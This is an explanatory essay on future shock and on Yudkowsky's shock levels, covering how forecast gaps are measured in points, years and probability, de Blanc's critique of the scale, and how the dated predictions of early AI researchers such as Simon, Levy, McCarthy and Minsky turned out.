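# Future shock levels and the difficulty of forecasting technology a few years ahead

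## What future shock means and how a forecast gap is measured

Future shock is the stress and disorientation people feel when they meet more change than they can absorb in the time available. The American writer Alvin Toffler popularized the term in "The Future as a Way of Life", a 1965 article for the magazine *Horizon*, and in his bestselling book *Future Shock* (1970). In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, adapted the idea into a scale of "shock levels" that ranks people by how radical a technology they can consider calmly. Both ideas rest on the forecast gap, which is the difference between the technological change people expect over the next one to ten years and the change that arrives. Anyone who wrote down the expectation can measure the gap. It now matters a good deal for AI, because many decisions about AI depend on what the systems will be able to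 do in a few years.

### Toffler's claim and his evidence

Toffler modelled the idea on culture shock, in which the cues that normally guide a traveller's behaviour stop working. In the new country, yes may mean no and a fixed price may be open to haggling. In future shock, the person stays at home and the culture changes around them. Toffler thought this was worse, because most travellers know that the place they left is still there. In the 1965 article, quoted in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), he imagined a whole society moved at once into the new world and predicted "mass disorientation". The phrase "future shock" may be older. Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* traces it to a 1963 talk by Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman, who used it for the paralysis that fast technological change causes in a society.

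The book's main claim is that the rate of change has effects of its own, sometimes larger than those of its direction. Toffler complained that most research on change looks at where it leads. On this account, someone who marries, gets promoted and moves to a better house in one spring has used up part of a limited capacity to adapt, even though all three changes are welcome. Toffler wrote of an "adaptive range" of stimulation. People perform badly below it for lack of novelty, and future shock occurs above it, when their ability to cope fails. The symptoms he listed range from anxiety and hostility to physical illness, apathy and withdrawal.

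Toffler needed to show that change was speeding up and that this speed harms people. To show the first, he collected growth series: city populations, energy use, top travelling speeds and scientific papers. One of the better series came from Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who measured the time between an electrical appliance's first sale and its peak production. The average was 34 years for a group launched in the United States before 1920, including the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, and eight years for a group launched between 1939 and 1959, including television. This is decent evidence that products spread faster, but it doesn't measure how much each product changed a household, as critics later stressed.

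For evidence of the harm, Toffler relied mainly on the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe. They asked thousands of people in the United States and Japan to rank life changes by how much adjustment each one requires, and turned the rankings into points, with 100 for the death of a spouse, 20 for a move to a new home, and 13 for a vacation. People with high totals were more likely to fall ill in the following year. The best test used the scores to forecast illness. In August 1967 Rahe and Ransom Arthur, a Navy physician, gave a questionnaire on the past year's changes to roughly 3,000 men on three cruisers that were about to leave San Diego. Six months later researchers went through the ships' medical records. The 10 percent of men with the most change had suffered one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent with the least. The questionnaire did not ask whether a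 change was good or bad, which made the result so useful to Toffler.

The Navy study supports less than Toffler concluded from it. It counted events such as a new mortgage, trouble with a superior or a death in the family. None of these is a new technology, so the result bears on future shock only if technological change makes such events more frequent, which the study did not examine. A sailor who spent the year moving house and getting into trouble with the law may also have drunk more than his shipmates and fallen ill for that reason.

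The premise that welcome and unwelcome changes are equally stressful has held up worst. Later researchers tended to concentrate on negative events, according to *Acceleration of Anxiety, Depression, and Suicide*. *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder* goes further and disputes that practical change is what makes an event stressful, since a betrayal by someone close may do great damage without altering the daily routine. If this is right, whether a change is welcome matters more than Toffler allowed. The scale itself remains influential. *The social readjustment rating scale* reports that over 6,000 publications cite it, and also lists revisions meant to improve its validity and reliability.

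Toffler did have one result that supports him here. Lennart Levi, who ran a stress laboratory in Stockholm, showed young office workers a different film on each of four nights and measured their output of stress hormones. A bland travelogue lowered it, while a war film and a thriller raised it, as did a comedy that had the women roaring with laughter. Pleasant excitement therefore also puts the body on alert, at least for an evening, but this doesn't establish the much bigger claim that years of it make people ill.

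### Cultural lag, and the objection from history

Future shock is easy to confuse with an older idea, cultural lag. The sociologist William Ogburn introduced that term in 1922 for the delay between a change in material culture (tools, machines, buildings) and the adjustment of the laws, customs and institutions around it. *Social Change*, a 1924 review of his book, gives the example of the move from farming to industry, which disrupted the family's economic and social organisation until societies developed compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws. According to the summary on the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* page, most of what people call social problems are symptoms of such delays, and new lags appear as old ones close.

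Future shock happens to a person, whereas cultural lag is a relation between parts of a society. A tax code may trail the economy by forty years without disorienting anyone, because everybody is used to it. Toffler credited Ogburn with the idea of cultural lag and added a second lag, between how fast the environment changes and how fast people can respond. The remedies also differ, because a legislature can close a cultural lag by passing a law, but that does little for someone who can no longer keep up.

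The best objection to Toffler came within about a year of his book, in an essay also titled *Future Shock* (1971). It survives among old computer files under the initials JMC, which suggest that the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote it. The essay distinguishes the pace of technology from the rate of change in how people live. A nuclear power station is a great technical advance, but the light switch works exactly as before. Between 1890 and 1930, electric light, central heating, the telephone, the car, the cinema and radio all came into mass use. Middle-class families gave up their servants and moved to the suburbs, and courtship changed once young people had cars. Television, on this view, only strengthened what radio had begun. The essay accepts that the strain of the late 1960s was real, but attributes it to social and political upheaval rather than to technology.

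Gordon, in *The Case against Future Shock*, makes the same comparison with later examples. A refrigerator that warns its owner about spoiling food is a minor change compared with refrigeration itself, which reorganised kitchens and shops and wiped out the ice trade, and microsurgery is minor compared with anaesthesia. Gordon thinks people a hundred years ago very likely experienced more future shock than people do now, and that if they came through it, human beings must be tougher than Toffler supposed. A futurist looking back in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) reached the same conclusion, but granted that one can make a compelling case either way. A critic of Toffler's book, writing for Resilience, dates the complaint that everything is speeding up at least to the Romans.

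Toffler could reasonably reply that a generation's survival does not show that it adapted without harm. He granted that humans are among the most adaptable of creatures and that a life without change would be no life, but he argued that their capacity to adapt is limited and that each adjustment wears the body down a little. People who lived through the years from 1890 to 1930 may have suffered harm that nobody recorded, and most of a population may adapt while a minority breaks down.

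This reply relies on harm that no one has counted. Gioia's argument has a similar problem. Gioia watched people stare at their phones in 2023 and concluded that technology had numbed them, the opposite of what Toffler predicted. But Toffler listed apathy and withdrawal as symptoms of future shock, so a defender could count numbed people as victims too. If both agitation and apathy are symptoms, it is hard to say what a society free of future shock would look like. Neither side has a unit of measurement. Gordon says the comparison holds if one could adequately judge such a measure, and Toffler conceded that there is no absolute way to measure change. The question of whether 1910 or 1970 was the more shocking year to live through probably has no answer in that form.

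### From a feeling to a number

One part of Toffler's theory can be measured. He observed that children learn how long things last, such as less than an hour for a meal, about six hours for a school day, and many years for a relationship with a grandparent. He called these "durational expectancies" and argued that people who have adjusted theirs to a faster world are surprised less often than people whose expectancies have stopped changing. He cited a similar mechanism in physiology, described by the Soviet scientist E. N. Sokolov, in which the brain compares incoming stimuli with stored models and the body's alerting response follows only when nothing matches.

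In both cases the shock depends on the expectation as much as on the event, so the same invention can stun one person and bore another. Boing Boing quotes Marina Gorbis of the Institute for the Future, who called future shock "highly unevenly distributed". This suggests measuring how far the outcome fell outside what a particular person expected, rather than how much the world changed. Two people who disagree can check that gap, but it doesn't measure distress. A worker who has known for months that the factory will close may be miserable without being surprised, and a wrong guess about next year's computer chips upsets hardly anyone.

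A forecast can be checked only if it is definite, and Toffler declined to make his definite. He asked readers to supply a "probably" before every "will" and to take his dates loosely. The 1971 essay was not much more exact. It predicted that rapid technological change in living patterns would return in another five to ten years. Ready-made personal computers went on sale to the general public in 1977, but by 1981 few households owned one. Whether the prediction came true depends on what "rapid" and "living patterns" mean, and nobody had defined them beforehand.

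Forecasters use resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance, to decide whether a question has been resolved and what the answer is. For questions about AI, the rules often refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems and compare progress over time. Good criteria specify the benchmark, the date, the systems that count and the number of attempts each system gets. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to.

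A point forecast gives a single value or date, such as "40% in two years", without indicating how likely other values are. A probability forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes. The forecast gap is the signed difference between forecast and outcome, measured either in units of the quantity or in years early or late. The sign distinguishes a forecaster who always expects too little from one who expects too much one year and too little the next.

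Probability forecasts can also be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten should happen. A single event can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, since events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. Even fifty events may not be enough if they all depend on the same trend, because the forecasts then tend to be wrong together. Superforecasters are generalists selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. That record is good evidence of how well they will forecast the next such question, but weaker evidence of how well they will forecast a technology ten years ahead.

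### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, the best AI system scores 20% on a benchmark today. A forecaster, Ana, expects the top score to reach 40% in two years and 80% in six. Two years later, the best system scores 80%.

In points, the gap was 40, because the score was 80% and the forecast was 40%. In years, the gap was four, because Ana had expected a score of 80% in year six and it came in year two. The third measure is the probability she had given to a score that high by that date, which can't be worked out from her forecasts of 40% for year two and 80% for year six. If she had also given a 10% chance to a score of 80% or more within two years, she considered the outcome unlikely but well within the possible. Her surprise would have been far greater if she had given it a chance of one in a thousand, though the gaps in points and years would be the same.

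Two more forecasters show how the measures can give different results. Ben expected fast progress at first, then long, slow progress on the hardest tasks. Carla expected little progress at first and then a jump.

| Forecaster | Score expected at two years | Year expected for 80% | Gap in points | Gap in years | Chance given to 80% or more at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 6 | 40 | 4 early | 10% |
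| Ben | 50% | 10 | 30 | 8 early | 4% |
| Carla | 30% | 4 | 50 | 2 early | 2% |

Ben did best in points, Carla in years and Ana in probability. On a graph of score against time, the gap in points is the vertical distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the gap in years is the horizontal distance. The steepness of the forecaster's own curve converts one into the other:

years early = gap in points ÷ points per year that the forecaster expected between year two and the date for 80%

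Dividing each person's miss by the yearly gain they expected over that period converts it from points to years. Ana missed by 40 points and expected 10 a year, so her gap is four years. Ben missed by only 30 points but expected 3.75 a year, so his gap is eight years. Carla missed by 50 points and expected 25 a year, so her gap is two years. The probability each of them gave to the actual result depends on how widely they spread their forecast around its middle value. Carla came closest on the date but had almost ruled out what happened.

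Toffler's phrase for future shock, the "premature arrival of the future", describes a gap in years, which is the natural measure for anyone who has to be ready by a certain date. But a gap in years can take a long time to measure. If a forecaster expects a score of 80% within two years and the score is then 35%, the shortfall of 45 points is known immediately, but the delay in years isn't known until the score reaches 80%, if it ever does. Near the top of the scale, a gap in points can make a large error in timing look small. Someone who expects 90% in two years and 95% in six, but sees 95% in two, is off by only 5 points even though the gap is four years, the same as Ana's.

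A single probability can make an uninformed forecaster look good. Someone who knew nothing about the benchmark and spread their bets evenly over every score from 0 to 100% would have given a 20% chance to a score of 80% or more, twice Ana's figure. They would also have given a 20% chance to a score below 20%, which Ana would have thought absurd. Telling the two forecasters apart takes a series of questions with different outcomes.

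## Yudkowsky's shock levels and what they measure

Yudkowsky's shock levels run from SL0 to SL4. They concern distress, which a forecast gap doesn't measure, so someone can have a shock level without ever having made a forecast. Toffler wrote about change that had already reached people, while Yudkowsky was describing how people react to hearing about change that may never come.

### The five levels

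Yudkowsky's original list, from 1999, gives each level some typical technologies and the kind of person who is comfortable with them.

| Level | Technologies | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person, including most journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred, the frontier as technology magazines describe it | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
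| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| SL3 | Molecular nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond the human, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

Molecular nanotechnology, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler made famous, means machines that build things atom by atom. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, and the Extropians were an optimistic branch of them who argued on a busy mailing list in the 1990s. The Singularity, as Yudkowsky used the word, is the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. Human-equivalent AI is therefore SL3, and SL4 begins with what comes after it.

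There were few Singularitarians. In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He passed on a complaint that nobody talking on the Extropians' list had the resources to do anything. He joked that the movement had too many brains for its money, and hoped to attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and science fiction authors.

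In *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for building smarter-than-human AI, Yudkowsky (1999) used shock levels in recruitment to decide how much to tell each audience. The general rule was to avoid jumps of more than two levels between the audience and the material. Concrete pictures of SL4 were for readers already at SL2 or above, while SL3 material was suitable for *Wired* or the technology site Slashdot. An article for people at SL1 or SL2 could mention nanotechnology and AI but should leave out godlike minds. Yudkowsky accepted that a jump of three levels might be unavoidable for the general public, because one can't say much about the Singularity without SL3 material.

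The plan was cautious because future shock strengthens every reaction, including hostile ones. But it also ruled out lying to readers. A first article could be vague about what a superhuman mind would do, so each reader could imagine as much as their own shock level allowed. It could not describe a tame future that the writer didn't believe in, because readers who went on to the more radical pages would rightly feel cheated.

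The two-level rule had little evidence behind it. In January 2000 the science fiction writer Damien Broderick told the Extropians' list that a flat announcement of such ideas makes most readers smirk and turn the page. Yudkowsky (2000) replied by asking whether Broderick had ever watched anyone do this, and whether it took one level of shock or two. The questions were sincere, and he said he couldn't answer the equivalent ones about his own way of writing. He also asked how many people were still shocked by nanotechnology now that *Time* magazine had covered it.

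If a magazine story can make an idea less shocking, then the levels hold only for a particular year and readership. Virtual reality headsets, an SL1 item in 1999, have long been on sale in ordinary shops. A person's level can rise because an idea has become familiar, even if they have learned nothing about whether or when the technology will work. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that brought the scale to its readers, pointed out that careful wording can also move people up the scale.

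### Calm, fascination and belief

People have used the scale to measure three different things, and most of the arguments about it come from mixing them up.

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* defines a shock level as the level of technology you are comfortable with, rather than the highest you have heard of. In October 2000, Alex Bokov suggested on the Extropians' list that New Agers score as high as Extropians and differ only in lacking critical thinking. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocks you. Someone at SL2 thinks about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He placed New Agers somewhere around SL -3, since pyramids could still impress them.

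In the same message Yudkowsky admitted that just about everyone was using shock levels to describe what fascinates people. He was inclined to accept that usage and thought he should probably revise the document. But fascination is close to the opposite of calm. On the original definition, being thrilled by uploading is a sign that it is still above your level. The Foresight Institute's rule for finding your own level was that lower levels seem boring and higher ones flaky.

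The word "flaky" already brings in the third reading, belief, because people tend to call an idea flaky when they doubt that it is true, however they feel about it. Yet people can easily be calm about an idea they don't believe. A neuroscientist who has thought for years about uploading, an SL3 technology, may be comfortable with it and still be sure that it can't be done. Conversely, someone may be convinced that superhuman AI, an SL4 technology, will arrive within the decade and be terrified by it.

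Yudkowsky distinguished possibilities from predictions, at least some of the time. In June 1999 he answered a request for new ideas about the future with a list called *Interesting Pieces of the Future*. In one entry, collaborative filtering, software that recommends things based on what similar users liked, wiped out the world's marketing industry. He introduced the entries as possibilities and "not necessarily predictions", so it would be unfair to call this one a failed forecast because advertising still exists.

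Under any of the three readings, the scale has no dates. Two people at SL3 can disagree by a century about when uploading will come, or about whether it ever will. A shock level alone is therefore not enough to calculate a forecast gap.

### De Blanc's argument

The most interesting criticism of the scale starts from the belief reading. Peter de Blanc (2010), in *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, argued that the levels exist only because people picture the future badly. The argument goes roughly like this:

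1. A higher shock level means belief in more powerful technologies, and careful thought and exposure to ideas tend to raise it.
2. A rational forecaster cannot expect their own estimate to rise.
3. Shock levels mostly do rise, so something is wrong with how people arrive at them.
4. The fault is that people imagine the single likeliest future, when they should spread their belief over many.

The rule about one's own estimate is a piece of ordinary probability. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, with each weighted by its chance:

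estimate now = sum of (chance of each possible finding × estimate after that finding)

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance and is waiting for the result of an experiment. They think the experiment has a 25% chance of success, which would raise their estimate to 50%. Failure must then lower it to 10%, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If they planned to stay at 20% after a failure, their later estimates would average 27.5%, so their estimate should already be 27.5%. In general, a forecaster who expects new evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

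The rule constrains the average change in an estimate, but it allows changes in one direction to be more common. In the example, the estimate falls three times out of four, but the occasional rise is larger. This makes de Blanc's puzzle somewhat harder to explain. Most ideas for radical technologies fail, so a sensible beginner gives each of them a low chance and should expect to lower most of those estimates after learning more. People who moved up the shock levels seem to have raised most of their estimates instead.

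De Blanc's explanation is that a person who pictures one future includes every technology they think more likely than not and drops the rest. In the example, two futurists, one ignorant and one knowledgeable, consider what might exist in a hundred years.

| | Ignorant futurist | Knowledgeable futurist |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 20% | 70% |
| Faster-than-light travel | 20% | 8% |
| Psychic powers | 20% | 1% |
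| Perpetual motion | 20% | 1% |
| Expected number of technologies | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Number in the likeliest future | 0 | 1 |

The expected number of breakthroughs is the sum of their chances. The ignorant futurist's four chances of 20% add up to 0.8, and so do the knowledgeable futurist's chances of 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. But when each describes a single future, the ignorant one rounds every 20% down to zero and predicts no new technology, while the knowledgeable one rounds 70% up and predicts molecular manufacturing. We call the first person SL0 and the second SL3, although the second's real advantage is knowing which technology to expect.

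A commenter on the post calculated the full odds, treating the four technologies as independent. The ignorant futurist gives about a 41% chance that none arrive, 41% that exactly one does, and 18% that two or more do. The knowledgeable futurist gives about 27%, 66% and 7%. The supposedly unshockable futurist therefore gives less than half as much probability to the wild outcomes, in which two or more arrive. The ignorant futurist pictures a future with none of the four technologies, yet gives a 59% chance that at least one will arrive.

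De Blanc called the rise in shock levels an example of "human insanity", which seems too harsh on this evidence. As the ignorant futurist learns more, the probabilities tend to move towards 0 or 100%, and some will probably cross 50%. Since none starts above 50%, the number above it can only rise. The futurist could foresee this and still be consistent, because the rule applies to the probabilities themselves and not to how many exceed 50%. It would be a mistake, though, to prepare only for a future with none of these technologies.

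De Blanc also chose the numbers so that both totals would equal 0.8. If the ignorant futurist had given each technology a 5% chance, the expected number would be 0.2, and the knowledgeable futurist would expect the more radical world however we pictured it. De Blanc claimed only that no simple relationship between knowledge and expected technology would remain, and the example shows that such a relationship isn't guaranteed. Arithmetic can't settle whether ignorant people actually give so many technologies such high probabilities.

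De Blanc made an exception for SL4 because it depends on one technology, superhuman intelligence. The lower levels combine many technologies, so a low chance for one can offset a high chance for another. A person who gives superhuman intelligence a 40% chance and a person who gives it 2% expect different futures, even though both would leave it out if they had to describe a single future.

### The replies

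The first reply in the comments was that a shock level is a fact about emotions. Someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can predict, without violating any law of probability, that they will be less afraid by the end. Getting used to radical ideas works the same way. Another commenter, a former Singularitarian, was happy to discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen.

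This seems right about the scale as Yudkowsky defined it, and that definition resolves the puzzle. But de Blanc's point about single pictures still applies to the many people who treat a high shock level as a sign of knowing what is coming.

Other replies accepted the belief reading but questioned whether a predictable rise shows anything wrong. If Alice knows more than Bob, she can predict how his beliefs will change as he learns what she knows. The rule only stops Bob from predicting the change himself. But this argument fails once Bob reads and believes that careful thought tends to raise people's shock levels, because he then has a reason to raise his estimates now.

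Whether he should believe it is a separate question. De Blanc wrote that higher levels "are considered more correct", and the former Singularitarian asked who considers them so. Alice, at SL4, thinks Bob makes progress whenever he moves towards her level, while Bob thinks Alice would improve by moving down. De Blanc said at the start that the post contained a mind projection fallacy, left in for readers to find. This is the mistake of treating something in one's own head as a feature of the world, and the passive "considered" is probably a good place to look for it. People also move down the scale, as the former Singularitarian apparently did, if the levels measure belief. Those who do may well stop posting to the forums where others measure the trend, which would make upward movement look more universal than it is.

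One commenter gave programmers as a clear example of people breaking the rule. Even those with decades of experience still underestimate how long a program will take and raise their estimates as the project goes on, though they have seen this happen many times and could correct for it on the first day. Another commenter blamed what he called "a rearguard retreat against the evidence", meaning that people change their views only when forced to, a little at a time and always in the same direction. Either habit would make shock levels rise predictably, and neither involves imagining a single future.

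A commenter's one-sentence reply was more damaging: most people never consider these possibilities. Someone who has not heard of molecular manufacturing has no probability for it, not even a 20% chance that gets rounded down, and their shock level rises when they learn of the idea. This probably describes the average person better than de Blanc's ignorant futurist, who already knows of the technologies. A survey could ask people at SL0 how likely each technology on the list is. Answers around 20% would favour de Blanc and a lack of any estimate would favour the commenter, but the question itself would introduce people to the idea.

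### Whether a high level brings accurate dates

If people at high shock levels saw the future better, their predicted dates should be at least somewhat more accurate. Yudkowsky is an obvious person to check because he devised the scale, in effect placed himself at the top of it, and published predicted dates at about the same time.

*The Plan to Singularity* estimates when technologies would arrive at "current rate, no Singularity", meaning that progress continues at the same pace and no other technology on the list arrives first to speed it up. For molecular nanotechnology, Yudkowsky started from a 2015 date that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler and adjusted it for later news. He gave a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, with the halfway point in 2012. After reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the halfway point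 to 2010 or earlier. He gave single dates for AI (2020) and uploading (2040).

The plan's target of 2005 to 2010 for a self-improving AI was a deadline rather than a forecast, and the plan states that 2010 was not the most likely date. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that could kill everyone, and he wanted a superhuman intelligence in place before then. By 2001, he was estimating that his team's AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", though he called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Although he had by then concluded that such an AI might need fewer resources than he used to think, he seems to have started treating his deadline as a forecast.

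The nanotechnology estimate failed badly. Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular machinery that Drexler described, so the 2012 halfway point is already off by 14 years, and the error is still growing. The 95% range ended in 2020, so Yudkowsky had left at most a 5% chance for what happened, and part of that 5% covered the years before 2002. A slowdown after 1999 would not excuse the estimate, because it would mean that he had misjudged the pace of the late nineties.

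The AI forecast is harder to score. No system in 2020 matched people across the full range of tasks, so the date was too early if "AI" meant human-equivalent AI. By 2026, AI systems outdid experts at some kinds of demanding work but fell short of them at others, so the size of the error depends on a definition that the plan didn't supply. Even so, the AI forecast was perhaps one decade off, while the nanotechnology forecast, made by the same person at the same shock level in the same document, was off by decades or worse.

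Yudkowsky also got the order of the technologies wrong, and his whole plan depended on that order. The plan called for building AI quickly because he thought nanotechnology was about ten years closer than AI. The scale could not have revealed this mistake, because it puts both technologies at SL3, along with uploading, which he expected thirty years after nanotechnology. The levels rank ideas by how much they disturb people, and there is no particular reason for technologies to arrive in that order.

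In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky recalled a "teenaged futurist" who had said in 1999 that AI would take off in 2020 and nanotechnological war would come before 2015. The character who speaks for him admits that the young man was plainly wrong, but says hardly anyone was putting probability distributions on such things in 1999. This is a little generous to his younger self, because *The Plan to Singularity* says that people should express beliefs in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". The nanotechnology estimate is such a curve, and it did worse than the single date for AI. De Blanc was right that a distribution holds more information than a single picture, but spreading belief over the years 2002 to 2020 doesn't help when the technology is much further away.

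Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, used some of these dates to argue that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky about AI. Garfinkel reports an even firmer version of the nanotechnology forecast, "no later than 2010", and describes it as a substantial part of the case for founding the institute where Yudkowsky went on to work. He acknowledges that he picked the examples to show a bias and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time and later disowned his early work. All of this matters a good deal for judging Yudkowsky's present views, but it matters less here, because at twenty he was as comfortable with SL4 as anyone and his dates were still poor.

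One person's record could be bad luck. The Extropians offer a second case, though on thinner evidence. According to Robert Munafo's *Extropianism*, a personal web page with passages from the late 1990s and from 2014, the movement expected the Singularity around 2027 in the late 1990s and nearer 2045 by 2014. The earlier date was an average over several methods. One of them fitted world population to a curve of the form

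population = C / (K − year)

which rises to infinity when the year reaches K, and K came out at 2027. Munafo noticed that the various methods all gave a date about thirty years ahead, in 1998 and again in 2014. The expected date had receded at roughly one year per year, and anyone who saw the pattern and thought it would go on should have moved their own date at once. These are one observer's round figures for a loose group of people, so they can't show how any individual's forecast changed.

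Neither case includes a comparison with people at low levels, who rarely published dates for uploading or the Singularity, so the two records can't show that a high level makes anyone's dates worse. A high level might even help, because a person who finds superhuman AI too disturbing or too silly to think about won't give it any probability. But the people at the top of the scale were an unrepresentative sample of calm people. Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list was for those who wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, and many of them hoped to build it themselves, which gave them a strong motive to believe that it was close.

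## Computing predictions that expected too much too soon

Like the Singularitarians, the founders of artificial intelligence forecast a technology that many of them hoped to build. Their predictions, and some later ones about networks, cars and hospitals, mostly came with dates, so the forecast gap is often easy to work out. These forecasts can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people remember them for having failed.

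### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of those founders, wrote a talk that Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957. They published it early in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. In the talk, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Gap |
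|---|---|---|
| A computer is the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | 30 years late |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 | 29 years late, if that theorem is important enough |
| A computer writes music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | Programs did this at some point before 1997 | No agreed date |
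| Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs | This never became true of most theories | Still open |

How far off Simon was about the theorem depends on the meaning of "important", which he left undefined. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, counts the prediction as fulfilled in December 1996, when a program called EQP proved that three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. The search took eight days and produced a fifteen-line proof. But Beeson also mentions a case from 1966, in which someone steering an older program noticed that an equation it had derived settled an open question. Simon was right with a year to spare if help from a machine is enough, but nearly sixty years too early if the theorem has to matter as much as those that AI proved in 2026.

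Simon reasoned from programs that already worked. One could tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and a third played a fair game of checkers. Logic Theorist, which he and Newell had written with Cliff Shaw, found proofs in mathematical logic. He warned the audience that there were still very few such programs. A year later, the three wrote that reaching the predicted programs would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing ones.

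The chess predictions were extrapolated from very weak play. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the programs' results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. In 1960 the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus thought that by 1965, nine years of work had achieved little beyond extending poor play from the small board to the full one.

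Dreyfus was relying on old results. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, pointed out that a newer program had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better, as more powerful computers later did at chess.

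A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves, so a program that checks them all must examine roughly 900 times as many positions to see one move further for each side. Simon and Newell hoped to avoid this by writing programs that looked only at promising moves, as people do. Deep Blue won mainly by examining around 200 million positions a second. Gobet writes in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon was pleased with the result but disappointed by how it was achieved.

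Simon never retracted his predictions. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. According to Gobet, Simon also thought the chess error was proportionally small. The machine took forty years instead of ten. A historian of science may consider a factor of four small, but it was a large error for anyone who had planned around the 1967 date. Simon also gave his reasons too much credit, since the champion program owed so little to the methods he was extrapolating from.

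### Levy's bet

In 1968 John McCarthy, who ran AI research at Stanford, told the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that none would, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. Three more AI specialists later joined McCarthy's side, raising the total to £1,250. Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* that no program was worth playing in a formal match until 1977. He won the bet in August 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, the best program of the day, by 3.5 points to 1.5.

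Levy was right about the ten years, but he also made longer forecasts. In a 1973 passage reproduced by the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he said he would still win if the bet were extended by another ten years. He guessed that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He would have won the extended bet, but only narrowly, because a program called Deep Thought beat him in 1989. His other two guesses were wrong, at least as judgments of playing strength. Two respected grandmasters had lost to machines by the end of 1989, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, and Kasparov lost to one in 1997.

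Levy's reason was that chess programs had made no conceptual progress in more than twenty years. This was a good reason to expect little by 1978 but not by 1997, because faster computers could improve the play without new concepts. Computers became champions largely without the better understanding of chess that Levy, like Simon, seems to have assumed they would need, and which Simon thought was close and Levy thought was far off.

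### Machines that could do any work

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from a 1960 essay, so the deadline was 1980, though writers usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks the forecast sounds less extreme in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face.

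But comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. Suppose a machine is ten times as fast as a person at bookkeeping and twice as fast at digging. As long as machines are scarce, more work gets done if the machine does the bookkeeping and the person digs. Simon could therefore expect people to keep their jobs while also believing that machines would be able to do all of them. He distinguished the two claims himself, starting one sentence with "technologically" and the next with "economically". The context softens his forecast about employment, but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

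*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that the economic half of Simon's essay, on how people and machines would share work, holds up remarkably well. Simon expected people to do best in jobs that need flexible thinking, senses and hands, and legs that can cross rough ground. The technical half was due to come true by 1980 but still hasn't, because machines can't do all the physical work that people do.

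Marvin Minsky of MIT allowed more time, writing in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when a program could just about beat the world chess champion but none could hold a sensible conversation. His description fits the mid-2020s fairly well, so he was about thirty years early.

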